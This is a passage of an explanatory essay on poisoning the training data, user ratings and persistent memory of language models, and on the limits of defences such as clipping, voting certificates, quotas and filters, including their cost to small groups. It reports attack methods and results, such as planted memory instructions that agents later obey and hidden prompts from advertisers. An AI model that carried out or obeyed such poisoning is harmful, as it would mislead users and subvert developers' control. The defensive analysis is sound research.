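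The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not on their number. A data set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. One possible reason is that a general preference has no trigger to isolate it, so clean examples can dilute it. If so, a developer could weaken the attack by limiting how much of the training data comes from any one supplier. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, as could happen if a developer bought or downloaded an entire data set from the attacker.

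### Certificates for generated text

Filters can miss poison completely, so a guarantee that does not depend on finding it would be valuable. Partition-and-vote defences provide this guarantee for classifiers, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* adapts them to text generation. Voting is harder for generated text because a model writes one token at a time, and each token affects all later ones. Many texts may also be equally acceptable, so a change in wording is not necessarily harmful.

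The paper therefore defines two guarantees against k changes to the training data. Stability means that no such changes can alter any token of an output. Validity means that no such changes can make the system produce a particular harmful output, though they may change the wording.

Suppose 20 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on the first word of an answer. Seven choose "To", six choose "You", five choose "First", and two choose a word that begins a harmful answer. One poisoned example can change at most one vote. Switching a vote from "To" to "You" changes the output, so the choice of "To" is not stable against even one poisoned example. But the harmful word needs three more votes, two from "To" and one from "You", to tie for first place with five, so two poisoned examples cannot produce it.

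For longer outputs, the models vote on each token in turn, given the tokens already chosen. The guarantee for the whole text is the weakest of the guarantees for its tokens. The models can instead vote on short phrases, which takes less computation but can give a looser guarantee.

The strongest results concern agents that choose among software tools. The 50,000 training examples covered 150 tools and were split among 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The maximum possible with 500 models is about 250, so the copies must have been nearly unanimous. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. But running the copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds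 per answer instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times as fast, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Guarantees for preference training were much weaker. The researchers divided the data among 20 copies of each of three models, which had between one and four billion parameters. With an ordinary vote, the first token was stable against one changed example in 86% to 95% of cases, and against nine, the most that a vote of 20 models can guarantee, in 10% to 46%. Validity lasted longer. On average, an attacker who changed one example could not make the system follow a given harmful answer for 20 to 25 tokens, or for eight or nine tokens after changing nine examples. When the attacker had to spread the same nine changes over a batch of prompts, this rose to 21 to 23 tokens. The paper also lists instruction following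 as a task but gives no separate figures for it.

Voting did better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen subject after a trigger. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models, but at most 6% of the time against the vote.

These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in all of them. Extending the guarantee to pretraining, so that it withstood any 250 poisoned documents, would take at least 501 models, even if they would all agree without the poison. If the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model were split evenly among them, each would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters.

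A vote among fewer models might still stop a real attack. If the 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly across ten models, each model would receive about 25, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. An attacker who knew how the program divided the data could concentrate the poisoned documents in fewer models' shares, but would still have to backdoor most of the models.

### Ratings from users

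Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and some developers train later versions on these ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that users can influence what the model learns this way, even though they cannot write the answers themselves. They prompt the model to produce a false statement some of the time and mark the answer as good when it does.

In one experiment, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones taught a model with seven billion parameters to prefer false financial news. It chose the false statement in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without the poison. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other matters and so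 don't counteract them. Because this attack also used no trigger, the lack of one cannot fully explain why Phantom Transfer depends on the share of poisoned data.

Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the danger because they show the model the false statement. When the researchers asked open questions, false claims about finance or an invented animal did not appear even with 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Teaching the model to write insecure code was much easier. After only 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, 60% of the programs it wrote contained the flaw. The model had presumably seen such code during pretraining, so the ratings only had to make it more likely. The attack was also much weaker with a second training method, with success rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

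Hillel and colleagues counted ratings, not users, so the effect of a per-user limit has to be inferred. A cap of 1% of the ratings per user would not have stopped the attack that used 100 of 10,000 ratings. A limit of ten ratings per account would have forced the attacker to open ten accounts, which is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

Voting could make such a limit more useful. If a program put all of an account's ratings into the same part of the data, each dishonest account could change only one model's vote. A unanimous vote of 20 models would then withstand nine dishonest accounts, however many ratings each sent.

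### When the attacker supplies all the data

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public. In either case, an attacker can supply the entire training set, for example to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. Limits on the attacker's share, robust averages and votes are useless here because there are no honest data to outweigh the poison. Clipping only slows the attack, as it did in the one-parameter example once the attacker had more than half of the data.

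Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, surveyed defences against harmful fine-tuning and tested some of them under the same conditions. Some defences prepare the model beforehand so that harmful training has less effect. Others restrict the updates during fine-tuning, for instance by penalizing changes that weaken the model's safety training, and others try to repair the model afterwards. Defences applied at one stage rarely worked against attacks made at another. Their success also depended on the type of model and on whether it had already had safety training.

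The survey also found that completely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. A company therefore cannot protect its model just by rejecting harmful examples, and a customer may do the damage by accident.

Attacks did not always carry over from one model to another. Some that edit a model's parameters directly worked on older models but lost much of their effect on recent ones. A backdoor that reportedly spreads almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models with one to four billion parameters. Defences that work on one model may also fail on another, so these results give little reason to think that developers can yet make models reliably resistant.

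A company that runs the fine-tuning can limit the number of steps, choose the learning rate and test the model before releasing it to the customer. These measures don't restrain someone who has downloaded the parameters, because that person controls the update rule. The developer can then only try to make harmful training slower or more expensive.

### What developers can do

The best-documented precautions are in openly published training pipelines, and they are mainly meant to improve data quality. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested removes duplicates, pages in other languages and text that looks poor or repetitive. After conversion to plain text, its filters passed similar shares of pages with their original comments (7.2%) and pages with planted ones (5.5%). Commercial developers may have other safeguards, but Hillel and colleagues point out that outside researchers cannot evaluate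 them.

Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight in training. Four of the researchers work at Anthropic, but the paper does not describe the company's practice. Draganov and colleagues want developers to record where their data come from and to audit finished models by examining their internal workings as well as their answers.

Hu and colleagues think checking what an agent does is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures leave the backdoor in the model, but they can stop the agent from running the attacker's program whatever the trigger is.

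## Does limiting control amount to a general defence?

Zhu gave no argument for his suggestion that limiting an attacker's control might work as a generic defence. One can reconstruct an argument from the rest of his control view:

1. Every attack on training acts through the learner's update rule.
2. An attacker can do harm only by moving the learner to a harmful state.
3. A defender can shrink the attacker's reachable set without shrinking what honest data can teach by as much.
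4. Limiting control therefore protects a learner even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A filter may miss a new kind of poison because it has to recognise poison to block it. A bound on the states an attacker can push the system into is more general, since it covers every input within the attack budget. But it prevents harm only if the defender shrinks that set of states until none of them is harmful.

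### Attacks that bypass the training data

An attacker who breaks into a developer's computers can overwrite the model's stored parameters or edit the training program. Clipping and quotas don't prevent this, because the new parameters never pass through the update rule. A defender could count overwriting as an input, but then the attacker could reach every model in one step, whatever the learning rate or clipping limit. Protection has to come from ordinary computer security, such as access controls and file signatures.

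Assistants with a lasting memory raise a harder problem, because an attacker can steer them without breaking in. These assistants save notes from one session and read them back in later ones, so their behaviour can change while their parameters stay fixed. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe such a memory in the same form as a learner:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the record of that session, and U is whatever the memory system does to store it.

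They tested five memory systems with an agent that did office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker added one piece of text to something the agent read in its first session, such as an email, and did nothing more. They counted the runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. They repeated the test after a second language model had refined the text by trial and error.

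| Memory system | Poison stored | Later sessions in which the agent retrieved it | Runs with a later harmful action | The same, with refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |

The memory's design restricted the attacker somewhat. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and sometimes dropped the instruction. Graphiti nearly always stored it but often left it out of what it returned to the agent. Poisoned memories could also multiply, because an agent that obeyed the instruction might record having done so, and the new note made the instruction look like an established practice.

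Companies already use the method for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, in links it reviewed over 60 days. The prompts were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI, and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

A defender can include the memory in the state, so that the argument covers these attacks again. But the inputs then include every email, web page and document the assistant reads, and a language model decides what to keep. There is no gradient to clip, and one sentence may affect hundreds of later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences against ordinary hostile instructions do not make up for this, and that agents that store and retrieve more readily are easier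 to exploit.

One advantage of memory over parameters is that people can read it and delete entries. Microsoft's safeguards include showing users what the assistant has stored and separating users' instructions from outside content. That separation could fail with the advertising links, because clicking one enters the advertiser's text as if the user had typed it. The assistant therefore needs to identify the text as coming from a link.

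Limiting an attacker's control is a general defence only for the inputs the defender has thought to include. It covers new ways of using those inputs, but not attacks through inputs the defender overlooked.

### Harmful states close to harmless ones

Many of the limits in use restrict how far the parameters can move. These limits may not stop every attack, because a harmful model may be close to a harmless one. A backdoor, for example, may need only a small change to the parameters.

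Suppose a spam filter blocks a message when the score 2x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Let x₁ be 1 for messages that read like spam and −1 for others, and let x₂ count a rare string of characters that ordinary mail never contains. The parameter w₂ starts at 0. An attacker who lowers it to −0.05 changes no decision about ordinary mail, but spam that repeats the string 50 times now scores −0.5 and gets through. Raising the first parameter from 2 to 4 while w₂ stays at 0 would be a change 40 times as large, but it would not affect any decision.

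Zhu's formulation allows for this, because his attacker may accept any model that misclassifies a chosen item. A defender who knew the item could check whether the reachable set contained such a model, but one facing a backdoor does not know the trigger.

Partition-and-vote defences avoid this problem by bounding behaviour instead of distance. As each question arrives, even one containing an unknown trigger, the defender can calculate a certificate that poison within the budget did not change the answer, though the answer may still be wrong. Of these methods, partition-and-vote comes closest to the general defence in the argument, but it requires many separately trained models that mostly agree.

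The less demanding alternative is to measure a particular harm. *Fairis* (2026) deals with attackers who make a model treat groups unequally while keeping its accuracy almost unchanged. Their updates have normal sizes and produce normal predictions, so rules that discard unusual updates miss them. The paper's defence scores contributions for fairness and weights them accordingly. It can catch this attack because someone had already identified the harm, so it doesn't protect against harms that nobody has thought to measure.

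### The cost to small groups

The premise that a defender can restrict attackers more than honest contributors is roughly true for common kinds of data. Common examples tend to push the model in the same direction, so the model can still learn from them when each one's influence is limited. A small group has few examples, and these produce large gradients until the model learns them, so a program that has access only to gradients can misclassify them as poison.

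Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured how clipping and noise affect accuracy on an underrepresented class of handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. A model trained without clipping or noise classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. Either clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. With both, as in DP-SGD, it fell to 77%, while accuracy on 2s fell only to 98%.

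The combination did so much damage because the noise was large relative to what the 8s could contribute after clipping. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about twenty-eight 2s. Clipping limited each image's gradient to a length of 1, so the 8s together could contribute at most 2 or 3, and the 2s about 28. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, which is small compared with 28 but not with 2 or 3. Without clipping, the longer gradients of the 8s would have partly made up for their small number. Training for longer did not close the gap.

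Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in tasks that affect people more directly. In one, they trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and DP-SGD reduced its accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived the effect for a small neural network. In their upper bound on a group's loss, the part due to noise is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. All else equal, that part is 19 times as large for a group with 5% of the data as for one with 95%. It is also larger when clipping shortens the group's gradients more or when the features that identify its members are weaker.

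The size of the effect depends on the data. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained models on six data sets with ε = 5. DP-SGD lowered overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Tuning the learning rate and other settings for private training removed the extra gap on one of those four, narrowed it on another and did not help on the other two. Other measures of fairness gave different results. More noise does not always widen the gap, because enough noise makes a model inaccurate for every group.

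The best evidence that limiting control need not harm accuracy or fairness comes from *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023). They used DP-SGD to fine-tune a network on chest X-rays after it had been trained on public photographs. Performance gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were on average no larger than without privacy. Overall performance was only slightly lower, with a score of 89.2 on one data set compared with 90.0 without privacy. But most of these results used ε = 8, where the guarantee against poisoning allows one changed example to cut the expected value of the attacker's cost function to 0.03% of its value on clean data. The results are therefore weak evidence about fairness under limits strict enough to guarantee protection from an attacker.

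Pretraining may also help less when the public data differ from the private data. Xu and Chen pretrained a residual network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 37% at 67.5 degrees, though the rotation itself may have caused some of the fall.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes another remedy, which is to adjust the clipping limit for each group. This requires knowing who belongs to which group. It also makes poisoning easier, because an attacker who can claim membership of a small group gets that group's looser limit.

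Filters have the same problem as clipping. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested a filter that removed almost all the poison in some settings but also removed honest examples from small groups, which made the model less accurate for them. Much of this loss did not show up in average accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports a similar bias in a filter meant to protect privacy, and calls it "in some sense definitional". Models memorise unusual examples more than typical ones, so a filter that reduces memorisation has to remove more of the unusual ones.

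Limiting an attacker's control sometimes makes the model less accurate for everyone who uses it. Using gradient noise to push the success rate of the attack in *Witches' Brew* below 15% reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20%.

Hospitals that train a model together face further limits on defence. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that the robust rule Krum needs at least 2f + 3 contributors to withstand f attackers, so four hospitals cannot use it against even one. The paper also distinguishes the damage an attacker does from the loss of the honest data that the same hospital would have supplied, which even a perfect defence cannot recover.

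### Two contributors who send the same data

Clipping, noise, most filters and robust averages work only from what contributors send, so they have no basis for treating a malicious contributor differently from a well-meaning one who sends the same data.

The defender mostly needs to know whether the data are correct and can ignore why someone sent them, because identical data have the same effect on a learner in the same state. If the data are correct, a hostile contributor does no harm by sending them, except perhaps by preparing the learner for a later attack. If they are wrong, the defender should want to limit their effect even when the contributor is honest.

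The data alone may not show whether a contributor is honest. One hospital's X-ray labels for a rare condition might contradict everyone else's because only its specialists recognise the condition, or because someone falsified the labels. A defence that sees only the files must treat both cases alike. Any limit that restricts every attacker therefore also restricts every honest contributor who sends what an attacker might have sent.

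To do better, a defender needs information from outside the data.

| Defence | Outside information | Could it treat the two contributors differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, noise, robust averages | None | No |
| Quotas | How much each account has already sent | Yes, if one has used up its quota |
| Voting by time period | When the data arrived | Yes, if they arrived in different periods |
| Identity checks and signatures | Who sent the data | Yes, if the defender trusts one sender more |
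| Trusted reference data | Examples known to be correct | No, but it may show whether the data are right |
| Audits | The result of an investigation | Yes, if it uncovers the intent |

Some outside information can mislead. *FoolsGold* gives less weight to contributors whose updates look too much alike, so it would penalise both contributors here, including the honest one. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) lists *FoolsGold* among the defences against colluding or fake contributors, and studies how rules and audits change contributors' incentives. The prospect of an audit might deter the hostile contributor from sending anything, which no limit on the update rule can do.

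Reference data can remove the need for an honest majority. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs only one honest contributor and an honest server with its own trustworthy data. But reference data would help with the hospital's rare condition only if they included it.

### The best lesson and the best attack

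Zhu mentions that the control view applies equally to machine teaching, which is the task of finding the best training data to lead a student to a known target. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) explains that a teacher and a poisoner both try to bring a learner close to a target model with little effort, and differ only in their intentions. The student may also be a person, as when a program chooses which rock samples to show a geology student or when to repeat a vocabulary card.

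In one of their examples, a student has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1, above which the right answer is yes. To get within 0.001 of it, a student who receives random examples needs about 1,000, and one who chooses the questions needs about 10. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. An attacker could teach any false cutoff the same way, with two examples.

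If the learner gave each example less influence, both the teacher and the attacker would need more examples. Checking the labels restricts the attacker more than the teacher. The teacher's two examples pass the check, while an attacker limited to correct labels can leave the student uncertain but cannot make the student rule out the true cutoff. The defender can check the labels here because someone already knows the right ones.

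Even a check that labels are correct can hinder a teacher. Suppose a student predicts y = wx with a penalty on large w, and the teacher wants w to be 1. With the penalty in one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a single lesson with x = 1 sets w to half the label, so the teacher has to use the label 2 instead of the correct label, 1. A teacher who may use only correct labels would have to give the lesson 99 times to bring w to 0.99, and could never bring it to exactly 1.

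### The developer needs control too

Developers correct a model largely through the same update rule that an attacker exploits. Souly and colleagues removed a backdoor with 2,000 corrective examples. Both the backdoor and its removal relied on a small amount of data being able to change the model, so a limit on each example's effect would have slowed the correction as well as the attack.

Some limits make the developer's work easier. If someone asks a company to delete their data, a system that trains separate models on separate parts of its data has to retrain only the models that used that person's data. But small groups may again be worse affected. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, cites work in which preparing a model for such requests made it disproportionately less useful for minority groups.

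The developer also has options that an outside contributor lacks, such as restoring a saved copy, raising the clipping limit or retraining from scratch. These depend on the developer's authority over the system, so a defender can tightly restrict outsiders' data without restricting the developer's corrections. That authority makes the developer's account a valuable target. If the developer buys a poisoned data set and treats it as trusted, those restrictions won't apply to the attacker's data.
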